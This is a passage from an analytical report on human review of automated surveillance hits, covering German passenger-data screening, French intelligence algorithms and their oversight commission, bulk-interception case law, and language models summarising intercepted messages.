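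The biggest jump in the confirmation rate, between 2023 and 2024, also seems to come from a change in counting. Until 2023 the government compared individual hits with confirmed cases, which made the rate look too low because one case can contain several hits. The 2024 figures, in the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), count cases at both stages. If passengers in 2023 had produced cases at the 2024 rate, there would have been about 175,000 cases, and reviewers would have confirmed about 39% of them, so the true rate may hardly have changed.

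Dividing by the number of passengers makes the years easier to compare:

| Period | Machine results per 100,000 passengers | Confirmed cases per 100,000 passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 769 hits | 79 |
| 2021 | 494 hits | 75 |
| First half of 2022 | 401 hits | 74 |
| 2023 | 305 hits | 55 |
| 2024 | 139 cases | 59 |
| 2025 | 140 cases | 57 |

Between 2020 and the first half of 2022, the number of hits per passenger almost halved, while the number of confirmed cases fell only slightly. So the confirmation rate rose because reviewers received fewer hits that they would have rejected, not because they passed on more passengers. This points to better matching, but it doesn't rule out more deference, since reviewers who received fewer bad hits could also have checked the remaining hits less carefully.

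In 2023 the number of confirmed cases per passenger fell by about a quarter. From 1 February, the unit applied the EU court's requirement that an offence have an objective link with air travel, and it trained its reviewers for the stricter checks. Two weeks later it stopped screening flights within the EU unless an assessment justified the screening. The change in flights may explain part of the fall, but the timing is at least consistent with reviewers applying a stricter legal standard.

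### Missing birth dates

The government blamed the early errors on the airlines' data. It said in *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (Bundesregierung, 2019) that most airlines did not collect or send dates of birth or other details that would reliably identify a passenger. It denied that different spellings of names were the main problem or that the BKA's matching software was weak.

Others have blamed similar names, but the two explanations overlap. If software has a passenger's name but no date of birth, it will flag passengers who share a name with a wanted person. It will flag more people if it accepts similar spellings or, like the German system, also searches for aliases.

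The German federal government also objected to the term "false hits". It said that the system produced "technical hits" and that sorting them by hand was part of the procedure set by law. It saw no room to improve Germany's legal or technical implementation under the existing directive, although reviewers were rejecting 99.7% of the hits. This is close to what Green warns about, since the government cited human review when asked how it would reduce the machine's errors.

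The data have probably improved since then, because the mix of airlines has changed a great deal. About 20 were connected in spring 2019, half of them only for testing, compared with 423 in June 2026. New EU rules will also require airlines to send data from passengers' identity documents through a central router, which should help verify the bookings. The router was still being built in June 2026.

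### Errors that nobody counts

German reviewers rejected more than half of the cases in 2025, so they don't approve everything. But a high rejection rate is easy to achieve when most hits are wrong. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 hits, ten of which are correct, and rejects 990 at random. The rejection rate would be 99%, but the reviewer would probably have rejected all ten correct hits.

The German reviewers compare every available detail in the booking with the police alert. But when a booking contains little more than a common name, they may have no basis for confirming a hit, even if it is correct. Some of the early rejections could therefore be due to a lack of information rather than a mistaken match.

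Germany could use data it already has to check for wrongly rejected hits. On selected routes, the Federal Police separately check passengers' identity data against wanted lists. In 2025 they checked about 26.7 million records and got 20,161 hits on people and 5,561 on objects, according to the federal government. For some of these people, the unit may already have rejected a hit on their booking for the same flight. Comparing the two sets of results would give at least a partial measure of wrong rejections, but the government publishes no such comparison. It also doesn't publish how many people officers stopped at the airport and found to be the wrong person, which would help measure wrong confirmations.

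### Other countries' figures

Across the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reports that automated screening flagged 0.25% of passengers in 2018 and that units passed on 0.04% of all passengers after review. In 2019 the shares were 0.59% and 0.11%. Reviewers therefore rejected about 84% of flagged passengers in 2018 and 81% in 2019, so the EU court's figure of "at least five out of six" is slightly too high for 2019.

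The European Commission presented the low shares as evidence that the systems were well targeted and left most travellers alone. Passengers who were never flagged were left alone, but reviewers examined and cleared four or five flagged passengers for each one they passed on. The Commission acknowledged in the same document that false positives interfere with people's rights more than mere storage does, because staff never see data that are only stored.

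It also found that all the states had made human review a legal duty. As evidence that this happens in practice, it cited the design of computer systems and internal procedures that require staff to verify matches. It did not report any test of whether reviewers made the right decisions.

These averages are a poor standard for judging individual countries. German reviewers rejected about 98% of hits in 2019, far more than the EU average, but this may be due more to missing birth dates than to how careful the reviewers were. The Commission warned that national statistics were "not fully standardised" and that countries collected data on different shares of their passengers. One country's figures can also be hard to compare over time. The Austrian government told Parliament that 2019 was unsuitable for a direct comparison with 2020 because Austrian Airlines had only started sending data in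 February 2019.

### Pattern matches disappear from the results

Germany's figures mostly describe list matches. Pattern matching was not yet available in spring 2019, so all the early rejections concerned possible matches with police alerts. In 2025 pattern matches made up less than 2% of cases.

According to the German government, the unit creates patterns from written requests by the Federal Police, customs or another authority. Each request lists incriminating and exonerating features, based on what the authority knows about how particular offenders operate. The unit turns the request into a search. It sometimes uses stored passenger data to make the features more specific, so that fewer people fit the pattern, and involves its data protection officer when it does. In 2022 no pattern was based on passenger data alone. The law requires a check of each pattern at least every six months,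 but patterns can remain in use for years. One active in October 2025 had been running since December 2021.

In October 2025, 83 patterns were active, 53 of them for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the BKA. The patterns used that year produced 4,615 cases, or about one a week for each pattern if the number in use stayed near 83. They flagged only about one passenger in 38,000, while the system in the first section's example flagged one person in 1,000. The German patterns therefore seem much narrower, and reviewers should have time to study the cases closely.

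The government doesn't say how many of these pattern matches the reviewers confirmed, and the overall confirmation rate, about 41% in 2025, doesn't show it. Reviewers could have reached that rate by confirming every pattern match and 39.5% of the list matches, or no pattern matches and 41.4% of the list matches.

The outcomes are also missing. The 12,819 measures cover only people who were the subject of a police alert, so a search that found drugs on a previously unknown passenger wouldn't be among them. The European Commission describes one such case, in which criteria based on earlier drug smugglers led to the arrest of an unknown passenger carrying four kilograms of heroin. It doesn't say how many other passengers met the same criteria, or how many of them were searched without result.

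## French intelligence algorithms and the two-step lifting of anonymity

Since 2015, the French intelligence services have been able to run algorithms over communications data to look for signs of a threat. The resulting alerts are pattern matches that don't name anyone, so analysts start with less information than reviewers in the German passenger-data unit, who compare a named traveller's booking with a police alert. To find out whom an alert concerns, a service needs a second authorisation. The Prime Minister's office decides whether to grant it after an outside commission gives its opinion.

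### From the algorithm to a name

France's intelligence law of 24 July 2015 created this power in Article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code. It also created the commission, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), which has nine members: two deputies, two senators, four judges and a specialist in electronic communications. The commission also gives opinions on requests for phone taps, hidden microphones and other surveillance techniques.

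A service that wants to run an algorithm must first explain it to the commission. The CNCTR's president, Vincent Mazauric, described this stage to deputies at a hearing in September 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 94*, 2025). The service presents the algorithm's design, purpose and reasoning, the commission asks why it is needed, and the members deliberate. Mazauric said they would not accept an algorithm that was too broad, because of the risk to people's freedom. They would also question one so narrow that it produced only one alert every six months, since it might not be necessary.

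The Prime Minister then decides whether to authorise the algorithm. The first authorisation lasts two months, and to renew it, the service must report how many identifiers the algorithm flagged and how relevant the alerts were.

The algorithms read connection data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The original article, quoted in the German Bundestag's *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021), required telecommunications companies to run the algorithms on their own networks. Since 2021 a service under the Prime Minister has run them instead.

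In its ten-year retrospective, the CNCTR (2025) explains that the software analyses anonymised data and produces an alert only when activity meets criteria fixed in advance. If analysts think an alert deserves attention, the service can ask to lift the person's anonymity. The commission gives a second opinion, and the Prime Minister or a delegate decides. The service must destroy the data within 60 days unless serious grounds confirm the threat. To then tap the person's phone, it must make a separate request, on which the commission gives another opinion.

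"Pseudonymised" is a more accurate term than "anonymised" here. EU data protection law uses it for data when somebody can restore the name, and still treats them as personal data. Movements and contacts can also identify a person without a name, as the location data in *Chatrie* showed.

### What the EU court required in 2020

In October 2020 the CJEU ruled on the French power in *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court described the analysis as general and indiscriminate screening of the data of everyone who uses electronic communications, including people with no apparent link to terrorism. It called the interference particularly serious, partly because the data could reveal what people had looked at online.

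The Court allowed states to use the technique for a strictly limited period when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the authorisation effectively and check that the threat exists and that officials respect the safeguards. The models and criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and must point to people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorist offences. Authorities must re-examine the models regularly.

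The Court also applied its rule from Opinion 1/15 that a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities take a measure that harms the individual concerned. It gave the example of collecting someone's connection data in real time, which it said also requires prior review by a court or an independent body with the power to make binding decisions.

It is less clear whether identifying someone counts as a harmful measure. If it does, a human has to re-examine the alert while it is still anonymous. Otherwise, re-examination can wait until analysts know whom the alert concerns and can look for an innocent explanation. The French procedure allows re-examination at either stage, since the commission gives an opinion before the identification and again before any individual surveillance.

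French law also fell short because the commission's opinions were only advisory. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, required a change, which Parliament made that July. If the Prime Minister now overrides an unfavourable opinion, the commission must refer the case to the Conseil d'État, which has 24 hours to rule. Mazauric said this had never happened, because the procedure was enough of a deterrent. No court automatically examines the commission's favourable opinions.

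Mazauric also insisted to the deputies that the algorithms are not mass surveillance, saying that an algorithm looks for certain behavioural signals in a defined population, not the whole population. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's description. Both could be accurate if the people in the "defined population" share some trait in their data, because the software may have to read many other people's records to find them. The authorisations may also limit the algorithms to part of the traffic. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but under the CJEU's reasoning, people whose records the software reads and discards are affected too.

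### Web addresses and organised crime

French legislators have widened the power several times, changing both the threats that services may look for and the data they may use.

| Stage | Purpose | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 law | Preventing terrorism, as a trial | Connection data |
| 2021 law | Preventing terrorism, permanently | Full web addresses (URLs) added |
| 2024 law | Foreign interference and threats to national defence added, as a trial | No change |
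| After the June 2025 ruling | No change | URLs removed |
| April 2026 bill | Organised crime added | URLs restored, with conditions |

A connection record may show only that a phone contacted a newspaper's website, while a URL can show which story the phone's owner read. The CNCTR therefore classes URLs as "mixed" data, partly technical and partly about content. Left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale cited this in 2025 when they proposed removing URLs from the legal article, arguing that their use threatened the secrecy of correspondence.

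That year Parliament instead voted, in a law on drug trafficking, to let services use the algorithms against organised crime. The CNCTR had supported this since its 2023 report, because it had come to see organised crime as a threat to the country's institutions. On 12 June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the provision, Article 15. Two deputies, Amirshahi and Regol (2025), welcomed the decision in *Loi Narcotrafic*, saying the article had allowed "massive" algorithmic processing of URLs and seriously infringed privacy. The President signed the rest of the law the next day, as *LOI no 2025-532 du 13 juin 2025* (2025).

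According to Mazauric, the Constitutional Council accepted that extending the algorithms to organised crime served a general interest. It objected to the use of URLs, which Parliament had allowed in 2021 under a rule the Council had never examined, because the limits on that use were too weak to be proportionate. Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement face aux ruptures du monde*, summarising a parliamentary report, notes that the ruling therefore also undercut the use of URLs for the existing purposes. Mazauric said the services had not yet used URLs in their algorithms, and he thought this had influenced the judges.

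The ruling also shows that human review is not always a sufficient legal defence. Analysts would have needed the same second authorisation to identify suspected drug traffickers, but this requirement didn't make up for the weak limits on what the software could read.

The government tried again in April 2026, in a bill updating its military spending plans. Article 18 of the bill would restore the use of URLs and extend the algorithms to organised crime (Sénat, 2026). Services could use a URL if its technical features revealed a targeted threat, such as a known method of cyberattack. They could also use URLs that "may" lead to resources if there were serious reasons to think those resources served such threats. Opponents argued in an Assemblée nationale amendment that this second condition could be interpreted very broadly.

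The bill did not separate the part of a URL that shows a connection from the part that reveals content. The Sénat quotes the parliamentary intelligence delegation's view that separating them would be technically impracticable and would make the tool much less useful. The conditions could still help reviewers, because an alert based on a visit to a site the service already knows to be dangerous is partly a list match, and someone can check whether the site belongs on the list. Reviewers have less to check when a URL only might lead to such a site.

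The bill became law as *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), ten days after the Constitutional Council ruled on it. The current scope of the power depends on what that ruling left of Article 18.

Organised crime also raises a problem under EU law. In its 2020 judgment, the CJEU accepted automated analysis as a response to threats to national security. In a 2022 Irish case about retained phone records, it refused to treat even particularly serious crime as such a threat. The CNCTR's argument that organised crime endangers institutions could answer this objection, but the government would have to show that the danger is that serious.

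### How many algorithms, and how many alerts

When Mazauric spoke to deputies in September 2025, the Prime Minister had authorised six algorithms and five were running. By June 2026, six were in service, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026), which reported on a government review of their use against terrorism.

The commission also estimates that 24,308 people were under surveillance by any technique in 2024, with a margin of error of 10%. But its key figures for the past decade include no count of algorithm alerts or of the people services identified from them. The commission should know how many identifiers the algorithms flag, since services have to report this when they ask for a renewal.

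In its retrospective, the CNCTR describes the algorithm as a useful filter that helps to find what deserves a closer look and allows earlier detection of dangerous behaviour. That explains what the algorithms are for, but judging how well they work would require knowing how many of the people identified turned out to be threats. The 60-day rule could provide a rough measure. If services had to destroy the data on nine out of ten people they identified because nothing confirmed the suspicion, most identifications would probably have been mistakes.

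### What the second step adds

The clearest benefit is that officials learn fewer names. In the first section's example, a system produced 90 true hits and about 10,000 false ones. If analysts studied those hits without seeing names, dismissed 60% of the false ones and kept 90% of the true ones, they would ask to identify about 4,080 people instead of 10,090. Around 6,000 innocent people would stay anonymous, but 98% of the people identified would still be innocent.

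Lifting anonymity in two steps eases the conflict between finding errors and protecting privacy, but doesn't remove it. The independent information that would clear someone, such as a job that explains frequent calls to a conflict zone, often becomes available only once the analyst knows who the person is. The anonymous stage is therefore best at removing obviously weak alerts, and the service still has to look for innocent explanations after it identifies the person.

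France also adds review by an outside body. The commission gives its opinion before the service learns the name, whereas nobody independent looks at a hit before the police receive it in the passenger-data system that the CJEU upheld in 2022. The commission's members don't have to meet the service's operational goals, although they too may worry about refusing a request that turns out to concern an attacker. But they see the service's case for identification before forming a view, and the face-matching experiments suggest that a second opinion formed this way is weaker than two opinions formed independently.

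The commission's review of the algorithm itself may matter more than the review of individual alerts, because members can object to overly broad or discriminatory criteria before the software processes any data. Someone reviewing alerts one at a time would struggle to notice such problems. This review resembles Green's proposal that an outside body approve an algorithm before officials use it, adapted to a programme whose details are secret. But Green would also require evidence that the human reviewers catch errors, which a description of the algorithm's design can't provide.

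### What the commission can find out

The law gives the commission permanent, complete and direct access to the automated processing and the data collected, and requires services to tell it about changes to the algorithm. But the commission needs staff and expertise to use that access. It has 22 employees, including several engineers, and Mazauric called the loss of technical competence its greatest risk.

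Fourteen of the employees are case officers, who handle about 100,000 requests a year for all techniques and carry out 120 to 130 inspections. One deputy said they receive around 400 requests a day, with deadlines of 24 to 72 hours. That would leave each officer about 15 minutes per request in a seven-hour day, without counting the inspections. New algorithms presumably get much more time because the members deliberate on them. Still, a journalist had reason in 2016 to portray the commission as overwhelmed.

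The commission also depends on the services for some of its tools. Mazauric welcomed an arrangement that lets his staff use one service's search tool, which he said had greatly increased what they could do. *Surveillance des communications internationales* (Intelligence Online, June 2026) reported that the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, had equipped the commission for its checks on international surveillance. Such tools make inspections faster, but inspectors need some way to verify that the tools show everything.

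The commission still cannot see some files. Services label them "sovereignty" files and say they contain information from other sources, such as informants, which the commission has no power to check. Mazauric told the Assemblée nationale that his staff should be able to check everything within the commission's remit, wherever a service stores it. If a service's reasons for identifying someone came partly from such a file, the commission might have to accept them without checking.

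The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) says that services have made progress in complying with the law but reports persistent irregularities. One deputy at the hearing listed surveillance that ran beyond the legal period, poor record-keeping and incomplete intelligence reports. These problems concern surveillance techniques in general, but they show that the commission's inspections can uncover irregularities after authorisation.

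### What the refusal rate shows

In 2025 the commission gave 447 unfavourable opinions, or 0.4% of requests across all surveillance techniques. The rate had fallen from 2% in 2016 to 0.4% in 2020, then risen to 1.1% in 2022 before falling again. Over the ten years, the commission objected to about 7,400 of nearly 836,000 requests.

The commission approves more than 99% of requests, but this rate alone doesn't show whether it reviews them carefully or defers to the services. Careful review could produce a similar rate because the commission receives only requests that a service has chosen to make, whereas the German passenger-data reviewers receive raw machine results. Services also learn over time what the commission will accept. The commission sends questions back before giving an opinion, which may lead a service to narrow or improve its request.

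The overall rate is even less informative about algorithm alerts. Suppose services made 300 requests to lift anonymity in 2025. The commission could have refused 100 of them, or none, and still have given 447 unfavourable opinions in total. Separate figures for identification requests would show how many the commission refused, and it could publish them without revealing what any algorithm looks for.

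## Bulk interception and the analyst who selects what to read

The French algorithms analyse records about communications, such as who called whom and when. In bulk interception, an intelligence service also copies the contents, by tapping the channels that carry international calls and internet traffic. Software discards most of the copies, and an analyst chooses which of the rest to open. Governments have argued that the process intrudes very little on people's privacy until an analyst opens a message. If they are right, the analyst's choice is the main protection for everyone whose messages the service has copied.

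The leading judgment on this argument is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The court, which is not an EU body, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The case concerned GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a law that Parliament has since replaced. On the same day, the court ruled on a similar Swedish system in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021).

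### From the cable to the index

GCHQ began by choosing the "bearers", or channels within the cables, that seemed most likely to carry foreign communications of interest. The government told the court that GCHQ had to copy everything on those bearers to get even a small part of what a known target abroad was sending, because internet messages travel in small packets that may take different routes.

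Software then searched the copies using strong selectors and complex queries. A strong selector is an identifier such as an email address or phone number. If GCHQ used only strong selectors, the system immediately discarded any message that didn't match. A complex query looks for messages that meet criteria an analyst expects to pick out useful material. Because complex queries take longer, the system kept messages for a few days, then automatically deleted those the query hadn't selected.

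Strong selectors produce list matches. Complex queries usually produce pattern matches, which an analyst may be able to check only by reading the message.

The selected messages went onto an index, and analysts could open only the items on it. Analysts influenced the result twice, first by writing the selectors and queries that set what the software looked for, and again by choosing which items to open.

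### What the Strasbourg court required

The court divided bulk interception into four stages and held that the right to privacy applies at each. The interference is not particularly significant when a service copies a message and immediately discards part of it, but it grows as the process continues. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines what someone wrote.

| Stage | What happens | Main safeguards |
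|---|---|---|
| Interception | The service copies traffic and stores it briefly | A body independent of the government approves the purpose and the bearers |
| Selection | Software applies selectors and queries | The approval covers at least the categories of selectors, and someone separate checks each selector tied to an identifiable person before use |
| Examination | An analyst opens selected items | The law sets out the procedure, and the service assesses necessity and proportionality and keeps detailed records |
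| Use | The service keeps, reports or shares the material | The law limits storage, and an independent body controls transfers to foreign services |

An independent authority must also supervise every stage. Anyone who suspects that a service has intercepted their messages must have an effective remedy. The state doesn't have to notify people of interception if they can complain to an independent body without having been notified, and that body can make binding decisions.

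The court did not require reasonable suspicion, although the CJEU requires it before a Passenger Information Unit forwards a hit. The court reasoned that bulk interception is mainly preventive and often starts without a specific target or offence. An analyst may therefore open a message because it could be informative, without suspecting the person who wrote it.

The court voted unanimously against the British interception regime and 15 to 2 against the Swedish one, according to its press releases *UK surveillance regime* (2021) and *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021).

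In the British system, a minister rather than an independent body approved interception warrants. Applications didn't have to state the categories of selectors, and nobody had to check selectors linked to identifiable people before they were used. The minister also issued a certificate describing what analysts could examine, but terms such as "material providing intelligence on terrorism" were so general that they hardly restricted the analysts. The European Court of Human Rights found the other rules on examining material adequate, including the duties of the analysts who opened it.

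Sweden already had a special court to approve interception, and the failings in its system came mostly at the end of the process. The European Court of Human Rights criticised Sweden for having no clear rule for destroying material that contained no personal data, and for weaknesses in the review of cases afterwards. Swedish law also didn't require the signals intelligence agency to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners, so the agency could pass on intimate details that had no significant intelligence value, however carefully its analysts had selected the original messages.

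*Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary on the British case, objects that the court no longer treated access to data as "a separate and further interference", as a smaller panel of the court had in an earlier judgment. The change could matter because a state has to justify a separate interference on its own terms. If reading is only a later stage of a single interference that grows more serious, judges may be more willing to let safeguards at one stage make up for weaknesses at another. The court did say that it would assess each system as a whole, but it also required the service to assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, which partly answers the objection.

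Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agrees with critics who called the two judgments a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". The court accepted that states may choose to run bulk interception. Its safeguards affect how they do so, but a state that adopts them all can continue to copy the traffic.

### Does it matter that nobody reads most of it?

The British government argued that interception meaningfully interferes with someone's privacy only if software selects a message for possible examination or an analyst examines it. Until then, it said, the message sits for a few days at most in an "amorphous soup" of data. The Dutch government, supporting the UK, argued that it was wrong to assume bulk interception is more intrusive than tapping one person's phone, because analysts probably study all or nearly all of the tapped calls but very few of the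 messages intercepted in bulk.

The applicants replied that the stored data were more like a well-indexed library in which officials could quickly find anything they wanted. They added that advances in machine learning could make storage and processing highly intrusive even if nobody viewed the messages.

The governments are right that reading a message is more serious than copying and deleting it, and the court's rising scale reflects this. But the court also held that storing information about someone's private life is itself an interference, even if the information is coded and only a few people, using a computer, could interpret it. A stored message exposes its author to a later search, and a service increases that exposure by keeping the message longer or writing broader queries, before any analyst gets involved.

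The low average chance of being read can also mislead. Suppose a service copies 100 million messages in a day, software puts 100,000 of them on the index, and analysts open 1,000. Analysts then read one message in 100,000. But if a journalist writes to a source whose email address is a selector, every intercepted message between them goes onto the index, where analysts open one in 100. If analysts chose at random, they would have about an even chance of opening at least one of 69 such messages, but they would probably pay more attention to some correspondents than to others.

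The analyst's choice can't be the main protection if earlier decisions determine what the analyst can choose from. A UK parliamentary committee cited by the court found that, in practice, the choice of bearers, selectors and searches determined which communications analysts examined. In the example, if a broader query put a million messages on the index, ten times as many could be read as before, even if each analyst was equally careful. This is why the lack of checks on selectors counted heavily against the UK.

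Analysts also choose messages for their intelligence value. A rule can make them consider the privacy of the people involved, but that isn't the purpose of their work.

Looking only at when someone reads a message is even less helpful for communications data, the kind that the French algorithms analyse. Software can combine these records to show a person's friends, movements and browsing, so an analyst may learn a great deal without opening a message. The court was not persuaded by the British government's argument that content is always more sensitive. It required the same safeguards for both kinds of data, though the rules need not be identical. Under the old British law, GCHQ needed a minister's certification to search content for someone known to be in the British Islands, but not to search communications data for that person.

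### Written reasons and the people who audit them

GCHQ required an analyst who added a selector to choose text from a drop-down menu and then explain in their own words why the search was necessary and proportionate. For a strong selector, the explanation had to cover why GCHQ wanted the target's messages, how the target used the address or number, and why the search wouldn't intrude too much on other people. Selectors used to find or develop new targets could run for at most three months before a review.

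Analysts had to give reasons again before they opened any material, recording why they needed it, why the minister's certificate covered it and why access was proportionate. The computer system blocked access until they had done so. Access lasted for a limited time, and to renew it, analysts had to update their reasons.

These rules have a clear advantage over a plain duty to review. The analyst has to justify opening a message before seeing it, so they can't use its contents to justify the decision afterwards. An inspector can also check the record. But a drop-down menu makes it easy to reuse standard reasons, and an analyst can write a convincing explanation for opening a message that turns out to be irrelevant.

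The Interception of Communications Commissioner, a former senior judge, inspected these records. His staff read the explanations for selectors and interviewed analysts. In 2016 they inspected 970 interception warrants, equivalent to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. The commissioner wrote that he "was impressed by the quality of the statements" that analysts prepared. Agencies had to report within two months on how they carried out his recommendations.

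The Strasbourg court accepted this as effective supervision. But GCHQ used many thousands of selectors, and the share of warrants that inspectors examined doesn't show what share of selectors or opened messages they checked. An analyst can also give good written reasons for a poor decision. To test the decisions, an inspector could sample opened messages, record what the analyst had expected to find in each, and count how often the contents matched. A low rate wouldn't prove carelessness, because intelligence work involves uncertainty, but inspectors could compare rates between teams and types of query.

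The UK has since changed the system. Janjeva and colleagues explain that the oversight body IPCO now approves bulk warrants, so a minister no longer decides alone. Agencies also need approval from IPCO's judges before they pick out confidential journalistic material from bulk interception, which would help the journalist in the example.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes generally good compliance among the 600 public authorities IPCO oversees. IPCO carried out 393 inspections that year. The intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency reported more errors than the year before, but none met the legal definition of a serious error. These totals cover many kinds of surveillance, from undercover officers to phone records, so they provide little information about analysts who examine bulk material. IPCO also continued to raise concerns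 about outdated computer systems authorities use to manage intercepted material.

The commissioner depends on the government for documents and funding. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused him access to certain documents, the first time a public authority had done so, and released them only in September 2024 after a challenge. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. IPCO warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections, while the agencies' growing use of AI gives it more to inspect.

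### Checks in Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany

Sweden puts more weight on approval in advance. Its Foreign Intelligence Court, whose president and vice-presidents are permanent judges, must authorise each mission. In urgent cases, the agency can issue a permit itself and submit it for rapid review. An independent lawyer or judge normally attends to argue for privacy in general, but doesn't represent any particular person. The agency may use a selector tied directly to an individual only if doing so is of "exceptional importance" to the mission.

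The European Court of Human Rights called this a significant safeguard but recognised its limits. The Swedish judges may struggle to assess proportionality if a request contains several thousand selectors, lists only categories, or expresses selectors as technical combinations of numbers and letters. Their problem is much like that of someone reviewing too many hits. They may understand the mission's purpose but be unable to tell whom the software will select.

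When a Swedish analyst searches a collection that contains personal data, the system records the selectors, the time, the analyst's name and the reason for the search. An inspector can use these logs to reconstruct what the analyst did and read the reason the analyst gave. But the Strasbourg court criticised Sweden because only internal instructions required the logs. It wanted the law to require them, so that the agency couldn't change the rule on its own.

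The Netherlands has a rule closer to Article 22 of the GDPR. Its 2017 intelligence act prohibits the services from taking measures against a person solely on the basis of automated data analysis. An analyst who opens a private message because software selected it probably hasn't yet taken a measure against anyone, so the rule does little to protect people whose messages turn out to be harmless. It is more useful if the service later wants to act on the result, because the Dutch oversight committee, the CTIVD, can then ask what the analyst added to the machine's finding. But if the analyst merely agreed with the machine, the word "solely" is as difficult to apply as it is in data protection law.

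In May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, must respect the privacy of foreigners' communications abroad. The court required extensive, continuous oversight by independent bodies, and said lawmakers might have to regulate the use of algorithms, in particular to ensure that those bodies can understand in principle how the algorithms work. Written reasons alone don't give auditors this understanding. An auditor can learn from them why an analyst opened a message, but has to be able to examine the software to find out why that message was on the index and thousands of others weren't.

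### Five questions about inspection

The Turing Institute study by Janjeva and colleagues offers a way to find such gaps before a service starts using a system. Its framework includes five groups of questions about human inspection:

- At which points do people inspect intermediate results, and how many automated filtering steps come first?
- Can a person understand those results and possibly act on them?
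- Does automated filtering feed another decision or system before anyone inspects it?
- How uncertain are the algorithms, and how does this affect the amount and sensitivity of the data people must inspect?
- Is the inspection feasible, given the number of staff and any upper limit on what they can review?

The third question matters most for bulk interception. If one program selects messages, another links their senders to other people, and a third ranks the results, an analyst may see only the final list. A result based on an early mistake could then appear to have independent support from several systems. Janjeva and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the cumulative intrusion from connected systems, which separate assessments of each tool could miss.

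The study offers five questions to guide judgment and doesn't set minimum answers. The questions draw partly on interviews and focus groups with only 14 people, most of them familiar with government or police work. An agency could answer all five honestly and still inspect messages poorly. But an agency that couldn't say how many messages its staff could inspect would have little basis for relying on their review as a safeguard.

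Some interviewees also pointed out that rules for handling data may have been written for human processes. One police lawyer's starting point was that a computer shouldn't do anything an agency wouldn't allow a person to do. By that standard, an agency that couldn't justify having staff read every intercepted message and take notes would need a new justification before giving the job to a machine.

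### When a language model reads first

Selectors and queries pick out messages without describing them. A language model can process whole messages, rank them by likely importance and summarise them, so an analyst may form an opinion about a message before opening it, or without opening it. Analysts have long relied on some processing. The Swedish agency, for example, decodes, structures and translates material before its analysts study it. But unlike a translation, which is supposed to preserve the whole message, a summary leaves most of it out.

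Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using AI models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. She wrote during a dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require US communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies choose their targets first rather than copying everything on a cable, but a target's mailbox can also contain messages from Americans and from many foreigners who are not targets.

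Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported disagreement over what a lapse would mean in practice. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection has continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a one-year certification in March. The law allows collection until that certification expires, and companies must still hand over data.

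In November, intelligence leaders and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore and extend the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do this through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme, takes over. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, among those pushing for renewal in the outgoing Congress. By 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

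Privacy groups want officials to get a warrant before they search the collected material for Americans' communications. An independent judge would then review the search first, much as the French commission examines a request to identify someone. The requirement would work best when an official types in an American's name or email address, because that gives a clear point at which to require approval.

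A language model could give an analyst private information about Americans without the analyst searching for them. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign target's contacts over the past month. The summary might describe an American's illness or political plans. The analyst could have found the same information by reading the whole mailbox, but the model makes such discoveries quicker and more common. A warrant rule limited to searches by name wouldn't cover them. Lawmakers could instead restrict what a model may reveal about Americans, but the model would then have to work out who is American, often from messages that don't mention nationality.

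### Does the analyst see the evidence?

Ranking helps analysts find more of the important messages without reading more. Suppose an index holds 10,000 messages, 20 of them important, and a team has time to read 200. If the analysts picked at random, they would find fewer than one important message on average. If a model placed 16 of the 20 in its top 200, analysts who read those 200 would open all 16, along with 184 irrelevant messages instead of nearly 200.

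But the analysts wouldn't see the four important messages that the model ranked too low. Even if they read another 200 messages at random from the remaining 9,800, they would have about a 92% chance of missing all four. The service would learn more by adding invented messages of known importance and checking where the model ranked them. This wouldn't catch every weakness, because real targets may write in ways the test's designers didn't anticipate.

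The time it takes to read messages has been an unofficial limit on surveillance, and summaries written by a language model remove much of that limit. An analyst would need 500 hours to read all 10,000 messages in the index at three minutes each, but only about 14 hours to read one-line summaries of them at five seconds each. A service could use summaries to avoid opening irrelevant messages, which would spare some people an official's close attention, but it could also use them to look briefly into everyone's private affairs.

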